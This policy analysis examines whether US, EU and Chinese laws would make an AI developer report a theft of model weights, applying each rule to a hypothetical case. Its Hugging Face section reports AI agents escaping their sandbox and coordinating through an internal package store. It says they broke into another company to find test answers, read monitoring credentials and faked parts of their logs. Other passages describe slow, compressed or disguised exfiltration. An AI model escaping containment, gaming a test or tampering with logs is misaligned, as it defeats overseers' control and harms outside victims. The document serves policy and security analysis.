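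California might not hear from the AI Office either. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena suggest using this to tell US authorities about AI security incidents. The natural partner would be the federal government, which would then have to pass the warning on to California. SB 53 allows Cal OES to send incident reports to the federal government, the governor, the legislature and appropriate state agencies, but it does not list foreign regulators.

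A report to Europe does not replace one to California either. SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate a federal reporting rule that developers can follow instead of the state's, but it has no such provision for foreign rules. The company in the example would have to file in July even if it had already sent the AI Office several reports.

Only operators covered by Chinese law would have to report the theft to the Chinese authorities. An American developer with no network or service in China would not have to tell them anything, even if the thief is in China or the stolen copy ends up there. But a Chinese developer that offered a sufficiently large model in Europe would have duties to the AI Office as well as to its provincial cyberspace office. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not mention location, so a Chinese company with customers in California might also owe Cal OES a report after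 an injury, though California could find this hard to enforce.

California's dates may change soon. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that the state published recommendations in November 2026 to expand safety incident reporting. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations and that governor-elect Xavier Becerra wants "full incident reporting" in the law. None of the bills had passed by early December. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed making any exfiltration of unreleased weights reportable when it occurs. If California adopted this and kept its 15-day deadline, the company would have to tell Cal OES by 25 April, ten days after it has to tell the AI Office and 66 days before the attack on the hospital.

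## Whether other US and EU laws would bring the theft to light

California's injury condition would matter much less if another law already required the company to report the theft. A defender of SB 53 could argue that several do, so an AI law doesn't need to cover break-ins itself. AI companies are subject to the same cybersecurity, securities and privacy laws as other companies, and some of those laws require a report within days even if nobody has been hurt.

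The argument that other US and EU laws would bring the theft to light works only if stealing weights alone would trigger one of them. If a thief copies only the weights, the company has no outage to report and no reason to notify customers.

### Disclosure to investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, roughly meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines an incident as an unauthorized occurrence that jeopardizes, among other things, the confidentiality of any information on a company's systems. This definition is broad enough to cover model weights, including those on systems the company uses but does not own, such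 as a cloud host's. It does not require a human culprit, so self-exfiltration would probably count.

The company then has to decide whether the theft is material. The SEC (2023) declined to set a dollar threshold in the rule, because some serious damage is hard to quantify. It also wrote that a company may know enough to decide before it has finished investigating, if the incident affects its "crown jewels" or someone has taken large quantities of particularly important data. A company that depends on its models for revenue would find it hard to argue that their theft was immaterial.

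Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earn most of their money from businesses other than AI models, so one of them could more easily conclude that the theft of a single unreleased model would not matter much to its investors. Under this rule, danger to other people counts only if it would also affect the company, for example through lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Companies can still disclose immaterial incidents voluntarily, and Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) reports that they increasingly do.

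Until 2026 the rule did not cover most specialist AI developers, because they were private. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, went public in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and Anthropic followed in November (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). OpenAI had not listed by late October, when Primack (*Anthropic files for its IPO*, 2026) expected Anthropic to list first. If OpenAI is still private, the rule does not apply to it.

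Suppose the invented San Francisco company is listed and decides on Monday 12 April 2027, two days after discovering the theft, that the theft is material. It must then disclose the theft by Friday 16 April, one day after its report to the AI Office is due. A slower decision would make this deadline later, but the company must decide "without unreasonable delay", and the SEC gives postponing a board committee's meeting as an example of such delay.

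Because the filing is public, Cal OES, the police and hospitals could all read it. But it is written for investors, and describes the incident and its likely effect on the company. It does not have to explain what the stolen model can do.

The Attorney General can also delay the filing if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days and be extended by another 30, then by 60 more in extraordinary circumstances. The SEC can extend it further. The invented company could therefore keep the theft from the public until 14 August, more than six weeks after the attack on the hospital.

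In that case the federal government would at least know about the theft. The Department of Justice (2023) tells companies that want to delay disclosure to contact the FBI immediately, and Skadden's *FBI, DOJ and SEC Publish Guidance* (2023) advises doing so even before the company has decided whether the incident is material. The SEC says that telling the government or other companies about an incident does not by itself mean the company has decided it is material, so a company can warn them without triggering the four-day deadline.

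In April 2026, five trade associations for banks and brokers asked the SEC to rescind the rule or narrow it significantly, according to Gharia (2026), in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*. The SEC does not appear to have proposed either change.

### The federal rule that is not yet in force

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, could close much more of the gap. It requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred. However, this duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and until then only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate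 Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November.

Weight theft would probably have to be reported under the rule that CISA proposed in 2024. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) explain in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that the proposal covers a substantial loss of confidentiality, even if the data is not itself critical infrastructure. It applies to organizations in 16 sectors, including information technology, if they are too large to count as small businesses or meet criteria for their sector. The leading AI developers are presumably all large enough. Unlike the SEC's rule, the proposal also covers unlisted companies, so it would apply to OpenAI.

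If the rule were in force as proposed, the invented company would have to report the theft to CISA by 13 April, two days before its European deadline and 98 days before its Californian one. Reporting would also be less risky for the company than it is in Europe, because the act limits how regulators can use a report against it. CISA could then warn likely targets, which its officials describe as one of the purposes of reporting.

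CISA may still narrow the rule. At public meetings in June 2026, many participants asked it to drop the size test, so that an AI developer would be covered only if it met the criteria for its sector. Several also predicted that the definition of an incident would bring the agency too many low-value reports, much as the Business Software Alliance had warned in California. CISA did not commit to changes, and Fein and colleagues expect the requirements to stay broadly the same.

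### State breach laws

Every US state requires companies to tell residents when someone obtains certain personal information about them, typically a name together with something like a Social Security or bank account number. California's law also requires a company that notifies more than 500 residents to send the Attorney General a sample of the notice. These laws apply to any AI developer with customers or staff in the state, whether or not the developer is publicly traded.

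Data breach notification laws would almost never apply to the theft of weights alone. Models memorize some of their training data, and researchers have extracted names and phone numbers from them. But a company could rarely tell whose sensitive details were in a stolen model, let alone notify those people. If the thief also took customer records, the company would have to send notices about the records but would not need to mention the model. The Attorney General might therefore learn of the break-in without learning that the thief also took the weights, which are more dangerous than the records.

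### The EU's other laws

In Europe, a company that signed the Code of Practice has already promised to report a theft of model weights. The EU's other laws matter more for companies that did not sign, such as Meta, and for cloud hosts.

The NIS2 Directive sets cybersecurity duties for operators of important services. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The reports go to the country's computer security incident response team or another national authority. According to Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws*, an incident is significant if it *could* cause severe disruption or financial loss to the operator, or considerable damage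 to other people.

The NIS2 directive does not name AI developers among the operators it covers, but it does cover cloud providers, data centers and social networks, so it applies to at least part of the business of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. For these services, the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 treats an incident as significant if it is capable of causing the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets, and closed weights are almost certainly trade secrets. Meta could therefore have to report a theft within a day. The company could argue that the duty concerns incidents affecting the services that NIS2 covers, and that the copying of a research model does not affect a social network.

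NIS2 is clearer for a cloud host. Under the same regulation, a cloud provider has a significant incident when a suspected attacker compromises the confidentiality of data stored in its service. A host would probably have to report the theft of a customer's weights even if it did not know what the files contained. It is less certain whether the duty covers a breach in an American data center.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Whether weights are personal data is disputed. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that its status depends on how easily someone could extract the data. A theft makes extraction easier because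 the thief can query the model without limits. A cautious company might therefore report the theft, but it could also argue that the risk to any particular person is small. The data protection authority would focus on the people whose data was in the model rather than on attacks the model could assist.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the law least suited to catching the theft of a model. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements, such as software and connected devices, have had 24 hours to give a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, an early warning of a severe incident or an actively exploited vulnerability. An incident is severe if it could weaken the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or put malicious code into the product or its users' systems, and copying a model does neither. The Act also covers only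 products on the market. An unreleased model is not yet on the market, and a model that customers reach only through a website is mostly a service.

Altering the weights in place could be different, if they were part of a product and the changes could make it run malicious code. The act could also produce an indirect clue to the theft. If the thief got in through an unknown flaw in another company's software, that company would have to report the flaw to ENISA once it knew someone was exploiting it, though ENISA might not hear about the stolen model.

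### Voluntary reports, and a breach that OpenAI kept quiet

A company can report a theft even when no law requires it. CISA accepts voluntary reports, and NIS2 lets any organization notify a national incident response team. An American company would presumably go to the FBI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also signed an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The Future of Life Institute's late 2025 comparison of company practices describes the agreement as covering threats that involve unauthorized access to frontier models. A theft fits that description well, but the information goes to competitors rather than to an authority, and it is unclear how the agreement works in practice.

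In the same comparison, the institute found only two promises to notify governments about dangerous models. Anthropic said it would tell a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, its second safety level. That notice would concern what the model can do, so it would not reveal a theft, though it might help officials understand one. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The theft of such a model could easily create that risk, since the thief can remove the safeguards. But the company would decide whether it had, and it said only that it aimed to share the information. The institute found no such promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

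OpenAI has shown how a company might use this discretion. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not take model weights, having never reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and, according to Dey and Timsina (2024), also told the board. The public learned of the theft only in July 2024, from a New York Times report carried by The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

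According to two people who spoke to the newspaper, the executives kept quiet because no information about customers or partners had been stolen. They also did not consider the breach a threat to national security, because they believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

A company whose weights had been stolen could give both reasons. If no customer data were taken, state breach laws would not cover the theft. The company's judgment about who the thief was would be less reliable, because a victim usually knows less than the FBI about who attacks American companies, and a private individual can sell a file to a government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo after the breach arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries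 from stealing its secrets. OpenAI said it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the FBI was notified of the 2026 hack before OpenAI noticed that its own agent was responsible. That attack had an outside victim with good reason to report it, whereas the theft of a developer's weights has no victim but the developer until someone uses them.

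### How much of the gap each route closes

The table applies each route to the invented company, which discovers on 10 April that someone has copied its weights and nothing else.

| Route | Do stolen weights alone trigger it? | Which developers | Who learns, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule | Yes, if the theft is material | Listed companies | The public, by 16 April if the company decides on 12 April |
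| CIRCIA, as proposed | Probably | Probably all large developers, once the rule is in force | CISA, by 13 April |
| State breach laws | Almost never | All with customers or staff in the state | Nobody |
| NIS2 | Probably, for the services it covers | Cloud providers, social networks and some others | A national response team, by 11 April |
| GDPR | Disputed | Any that handle Europeans' personal data | A data protection authority, by 13 April if at all |
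| Cyber Resilience Act | Rarely | Makers of software and devices sold in the EU | Usually nobody |
| Voluntary reports | The company decides | All | Whomever the company tells, with no deadline |

The defender of SB 53 is therefore mostly right about a company like Anthropic, which is publicly traded and depends on its models. Its investors would probably hear of a theft within weeks, unless the Attorney General delayed the filing. The argument fails for a private developer such as OpenAI, which currently has no clear duty under these American laws to tell anyone if its best model is stolen. CIRCIA would create one, without referring to AI, if CISA keeps the proposed scope.

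Europe's other laws add less, because the Code already covers most of the leading developers. They mainly extend reporting to cloud hosts, and perhaps to Meta. In both the US and the EU, the authority that receives the report would still have to learn from the company what the stolen model can do.

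## Whether a developer would notice the theft in time to report it

Most of the dates in the San Francisco company example depend on the assumption that it noticed the theft after 40 days. The deadlines in California, the EU and China start only once a company learns of an incident, so a company that never notices a theft can leave it unreported without missing any of them.

Late discovery also reduces the difference between the rules. A duty to report breaches gives an earlier warning only if the company discovers the theft before someone uses the stolen copy. If the company first learns of the theft from the hospital attack that hurt patients, the European and Californian deadlines start on the same day.

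### What gives a copy away

The most direct sign of theft is network traffic. A developer has few reasons to send a model's weights outside the data centers where it trains and runs the model, so a terabyte going to an unfamiliar address should set off an alarm. But a thief can send the file slowly. Sending a two-terabyte model over 40 days takes less than five megabits per second, about as much as one high-definition video stream. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) warns that a thief can also compress the weights first. If that shrank the file tenfold, half a megabit per second would be enough.

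A thief can disguise the traffic as well. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI. People upload files to that site all day, so such traffic could look ordinary. Terabytes would be harder to hide this way, though a thief with enough time might manage it.

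Access logs, the second source of evidence, record which account opened or copied a file. They work best against a thief who has to do something unusual to get in, and badly against one who has a valid login. In October 2026 an attacker used the credentials of Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, to read driver's license data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Uber's alerts never fired.

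An employee with permission to open the weights has the same advantage from the start. The 2024 US indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how long theft by an employee can go unnoticed. According to prosecutors, Ding pasted confidential material about Google's AI chips and data centers into a notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The main uploads began in May 2022, and Google found them around the end of 2023, some 19 months later. The same method would not work for a whole model, because weights are much larger than documents. But an employee who moves weights between servers as part of the job could make an extra copy that looks like the others.

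A state intelligence agency could combine all of these methods by recruiting an employee, getting in through a supplier, using software flaws that nobody else knows about, and deleting the logs on its way out. It also has little reason to reveal the copy afterwards.

The last common way to discover a theft is for the copy to turn up somewhere, which won't happen if the thief keeps it private. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* points out that a developer could easily recognize its own model if the thief published it or sold access to it, for example by training the model beforehand to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. Fine-tuning might remove this mark, and the developer can't try the passphrase on a model it can't access.

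### The leaks that announced themselves

The two best-known weight leaks were discovered because somebody posted the weights online. Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, a download link appeared on the forum 4chan. In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed its close resemblance to models from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on 31 January that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of an older Mistral model.

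Both companies found out within days of the posting, mostly because members of the public noticed it. Someone may have copied the Mistral model long before it was posted. In both cases, the copies came from people whom the developer or its customer had trusted with the file, not from a break-in at the developer.

No frontier developer has publicly confirmed that its weights were stolen in 2025 or 2026, but this is only weak evidence that no theft occurred. In the known cases, the person with the copy wanted everyone to have it, whereas a spy or criminal gang would want to keep it secret. A company that discovered such a theft might not announce it either, just as OpenAI did not announce that a hacker had got into its internal messages in 2023.

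### RAND's five security levels

How likely a theft is to succeed depends on who attempts it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company's defenses would probably stop.

| Level | Strongest attacker it would probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
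| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 professionals, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 professionals, several years, up to $1 billion |

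Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that getting there would take help from national security agencies. Besides insiders, every signatory of the EU's Code has to plan for an attacker that closely matches the one in the third row.

The levels describe whether a theft would succeed, not whether the company would notice it. But an attacker skilled enough to get past SL3 defenses is probably also skilled enough to hide, so a company is most likely to miss the thefts it is least able to prevent. A reporting duty will therefore tend to produce reports of clumsier thefts. Those still matter, because a gang that leaves traces can do a great deal of harm with a stolen model.

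Companies publish little about where they stand on this scale. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including limits on how much data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Those limits address the slow transfer described above if the company sets them low enough. Anthropic also said the new standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most sophisticated attackers, such as states that specifically target the company. This was the company's account of its own goals, and both models and hackers have become more capable since. An accident in 2026 gave much better evidence of how well a leading developer's monitoring performs.

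### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they escaped through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

- 26 May: Agents in training used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board for other agents, and instances of forbidden internet access.
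- 27 June: A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced this to a hacking test and advised that it could go on.
- 5 July: After an outage, staff found that someone had administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- 11–13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
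- 19 July: A new alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected that activity with Hugging Face.

The first alert that produced a result came 54 days after the agents first got online. There may have been even earlier signs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) relays a Reuters report that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, had found OpenAI agents sending odd files to Hugging Face's servers from 13 May. Researchers who reviewed this activity thought the agents were probing the servers, and found no evidence that it led to a breach.

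OpenAI's tools therefore worked in that people saw the warnings, but they did not conclude that something serious was going on. The staff who handled the July outage did not understand what the message board meant, although colleagues had seen it in May. OpenAI has since written that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. In early August, at the Black Hat security conference, it described the message board, the internet access in May and the July outage. Only the report of 26 August revealed that a team had noticed some of this in May, and that staff had let the test continue after the June alert.

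The same thing could easily happen with stolen weights, and the date of discovery would then be disputed. Suppose a monitoring tool flags an odd transfer on 27 June, the staff on call decide it is harmless, and a proper investigation on 19 July shows that it was a theft. The company would say it became aware on 19 July. A regulator might answer that the company had reason to suspect a theft three weeks earlier. The Code requires a report once the company reasonably suspects its model's involvement, so the answer would depend on how much the staff on call understood.

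Hugging Face, the victim, was quicker. The agents moved through its systems over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, and by the following Thursday it had found the intrusion, removed the attackers and told the public. An AI system that sorts security alerts had connected several weak signals, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then used AI to reconstruct what happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

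But Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it. The agents had worked from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that a customer of the cloud platform Modal had left open to anyone online (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). On 17 July OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

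OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection almost by luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. This is discouraging for a law like SB 53, which makes a theft reportable only when the company can link its model to an injury. OpenAI had the attacker's files on its own systems, but a company whose stolen model attacked a hospital from a criminal's computer would have nothing to compare with the hospital's evidence.

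No model weights are known to have left OpenAI or Hugging Face. OpenAI lists credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories among the things its agents took from Hugging Face. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts.

However, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. A human thief with that access might be able to interfere with that monitoring before taking the weights.

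By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down every use of the family of research models involved and locking up their weights, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version. A company that needs days to locate all its own copies of a model would have trouble noticing an unauthorised one, which is an argument for the register of copies that the EU's Code asks signatories to keep. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised tighter control over access to weights.

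### The two intrusions at Fireworks AI

The closest known case to a theft of weights in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, a company in San Mateo, California, that is not a frontier developer. It sells access to open models and has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October it found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first notice, three days later, it reported no sign that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets.

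The second intrusion began on 23 October, when hackers attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used it to get into those machines, and Fireworks detected this the same day, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026).

On 9 November Fireworks published an update saying that the intruder had reached the secrets, datasets and "incomplete" model weights of a limited number of customers. It had brought in Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, links the incomplete models to the first intrusion. By that account, Fireworks told the public that weights were involved 34 days after discovering that intrusion.

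Nothing published so far suggests that these were the weights of a closed frontier model. It is also unclear whether the intruder copied the weights or only had access to them, and whether an incomplete set would run. Fireworks linked the attack to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, so the intruder may not have been after the weights. This could delay the discovery of weight theft in other cases too, because a company that knows it is dealing with people stealing login credentials will check those first.

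Customers heard later than Fireworks did:

| Customer | Told by Fireworks |
|---|---|
| Uber | 9 October, three days after Fireworks found the first intrusion and two days after someone used the stolen credentials to reach Uber's data |
| Notion, a maker of workplace software | 2 November, about the incident; 6 November, that its customers' data might be affected |
| Customers affected by the second intrusion | 9 November, 16 days after Fireworks detected it |

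*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Notion started a second internal investigation after the second warning. If a developer kept its weights with such a host, the host's delay would add to the developer's own.

The two intrusions suggest that a company can notice a break-in much sooner than it can establish what the intruder took. Fireworks spotted the second one within a day but took weeks to tell customers. The EU's Code allows for this by accepting an incomplete first report. A rule that required a report only after proof of copying would have left the authorities uninformed for at least a month in a case like the first intrusion.

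### What a company has to investigate and keep

Fireworks learned about the weights because it kept investigating. The American AI laws would not force a developer to do the same. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, LaRoche (2026) argues that the state laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what they must investigate or what evidence they must keep.

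This matters most for a theft that the company suspects but cannot prove. Suppose a Californian developer finds an intruder in the systems that hold its weights, but cannot tell from its logs whether the intruder took a copy. Nobody has been hurt, so it has nothing to report under SB 53. It can close the case and let the logs expire on their usual schedule. If criminals injure someone with a similar model six months later, the company may be unable to tell whether the model was its own, and the state couldn't check either.

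The rule also gives companies an incentive not to look for thefts. A developer that keeps sparse logs will discover less, so its 15-day reporting period may never start. The reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois helps a little, but a company still needs facts to form that belief.

The framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish could help. If a company promised in it to keep certain logs for two years, the Attorney General could enforce that promise. But the section on incident response need only cover critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in injury. A framework could therefore satisfy the law without mentioning suspected thefts. The act's five-year retention rule covers the unredacted framework, not the server logs that would show a theft.

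Europe's Code goes further, with five-year record-keeping and regular updates to the AI Office. A company that suspected a theft in April could not drop the matter in May without telling the office why. This safeguard works only if the company still has useful logs when it first suspects a theft.

China's Cybersecurity Law covers that earlier stage by requiring network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Six months would be long enough for the hypothetical theft, which the company discovers after 40 days, and for the attack on the hospital four months after the copying. It would not have been long enough for a theft that stayed hidden as long as Ding's uploads.

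Companies have their own reasons to keep evidence, such as catching the thief, claiming on insurance or defending a lawsuit. OpenAI preserved the storage of the compromised Artifactory system on 5 July, two weeks before it understood why that mattered, and later hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. But a company that fears a regulator or a lawsuit also has reasons to keep less. State attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents only after it had publicly disclosed the incident, and they could not have made that request about a theft they did not know about.

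Missing evidence also makes a company's reassurances hard to interpret. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the logs reviewed so far does not prove that no data left. Fireworks' first notice was probably accurate about what the company had found at the time, but its account had changed a month later.

A short retention rule could require frontier developers to keep, for two years, the access and network logs of every system that holds unreleased weights, and to keep them longer once they suspect an intrusion. The main burdens would be storing the logs and protecting them from hackers. Companies would not have to tell the state anything new, so the objection that officials would receive too many trivial notices would not apply. The rule would also make a harm-based law work better, because a company that learned of an injury could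 check its logs to see whether its model had been stolen.

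## Whether the law should require a report before anyone is harmed

The hypothetical San Francisco company discovers the theft of its weights 81 days before criminals use the copy against a hospital. California's law does not require it to tell anyone in government during that time. Requiring an earlier report would take the company some effort and expose it to some risk, so the case for doing so depends largely on what an authority could do with the information.

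### What an authority could do with 81 days

Early notice has at least four uses, and each needs different information from the company:

| Use | Who could do it | What the company would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate the crime | The FBI or the police | Logs, and the accounts and addresses the thief used |
| Warn likely targets | CISA, Cal OES, or the regulators of hospitals, banks and utilities | What the model can do without its safeguards |
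| Check other developers | Any authority in contact with all of them | How the thief got in |
| Alert allied governments | The federal government or the European Commission | Which model it was, and any clue to where the copy went |

An SB 53 report needs to contain almost none of this. The law requires little more than the date of the incident, a short description and the reason it qualifies.

Investigators gain the most from an early start, because a thief may move the file through rented servers whose owners keep records for only a limited time. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute on a hypothetical case in which a foreign state broke into Hugging Face as OpenAI's models did. He thought the break-in would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking,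 and eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. Those penalties might deter the next thief but would come too late to help the hospital.

A warning could help the hospital if it was specific. Hospitals already know that criminals attack them, so a notice that a dangerous model had been stolen would change little. If they knew the model was good at finding flaws in a particular kind of medical software, they could decide which machines to update or disconnect first. The developer, which still has the model, could run its own copy on that software, find many of the flaws that the thief's copy would find, and report them to the manufacturer. An authority could arrange this with manufacturers that might not give an unfamiliar developer access to their software.

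A thief who got in through a shared supplier or a flaw in widely used software could also steal other AI companies' weights, or may already have done so. The leading developers can warn each other under their industry agreement, but an authority could also warn companies that have not signed it.

Foreign governments would want to know because the criminals could attack a hospital in any country. Arnold and Llerena, whose article on the Hugging Face hack makes the fullest case for earlier reports, add that the UK's AI Security Institute researches what models can do and could advise American officials. It might be able to judge the danger of a stolen model faster than a state office could.

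No authority could get the weights back. The police might seize a thief's computer, but they could not be sure that it held the only copy. An order to shut the model down would cut off the developer's customers while the thief's copy kept running. Officials might be able to make the copy harder to use. A criminal gang without enough advanced chips would have to rent them, and cloud companies could look out for the model if they knew it had been stolen. But a foreign intelligence service has its own computers and may never use the copy in a way that anyone notices. In that case the main benefit of a report would be that national security officials learned what a rival now had.

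### Reports as a way of finding things out

Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft should be reportable "even in the absence of harm". AI companies know far more than governments about their models and the risks, and may be reluctant to disclose what goes wrong. Mandatory reports narrow that gap in knowledge. A law defeats this purpose if it lets a company wait to report until it has established the facts that officials need to learn from the report.

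They based the argument on the Hugging Face hack, which did not kill or injure anyone. SB 53 could have covered the hack only through its clause on deception, and they doubted that the hack showed the increased catastrophic risk that the clause requires. In August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

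The question is less clear-cut than Snow's answer suggests. The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking, although KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Snow also spoke before outside researchers reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the hack. That is also debatable, because the bill required a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, and a company could have raised much the same doubts about that requirement.

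When weights are stolen, the missing facts are even harder to find, because the evidence is on a stranger's computer. An office that received reports of both thefts and attacks would be better placed than the developer to find them. If it learned in April that a model skilled at attacking medical software had been stolen, and in July that a hospital had suffered an unusually skilled attack, it could ask whether the two were connected. Neither the hospital nor the developer would know about both.

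Arnold and Llerena write that a law covering only massive damage or loss of life gives the government no information that it and the public will not already have. This criticism applies less well to weight theft, because the clause on weights requires just one injury and a report after the hospital attack would still reveal whose model the criminals had used. Their objection to the timing of reports is stronger, because a warning given after someone is hurt can protect only later victims.

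They also think many events other than theft are good candidates for reporting, including anything unexpected, anything that indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and any failure of safety or security. Companies could reasonably complain that "unexpected" covers much of what happens in a research lab. Copying a file is a much clearer event, so a lawmaker could accept their argument about theft and reject the broader list.

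California's own aims support requiring reports before anyone is harmed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the law is meant to ease an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones may leave people unprotected. SB 53 tries to produce more evidence so that later rules can be better. According to the report, California still has to make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. This doesn't imply support for reporting thefts before harm, and one of the report's examples is a government that wants reports "when models cause serious harm within their borders". But a law meant to gather evidence works poorly if a company can know for months that criminals have a dangerous model without having to report it.

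### The objections

Requiring reports before anyone is harmed could produce too many of them. A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover all the cyber incidents that AI companies experience. That limit is sensible, and Arnold and Llerena would match the breadth of the duty to the work it requires. The law can cover more kinds of incident if a report takes a few lines, and keep the narrow definitions for disclosures that take weeks to prepare. Arnold and Llerena also favor regular reports, so that companies don't have to write one for each incident. If the law widened what they cover, the quarterly summaries that large developers already send Cal OES could include the case of the employee who opens the weights through a clerical error, and only suspected copying would need a prompt notice.

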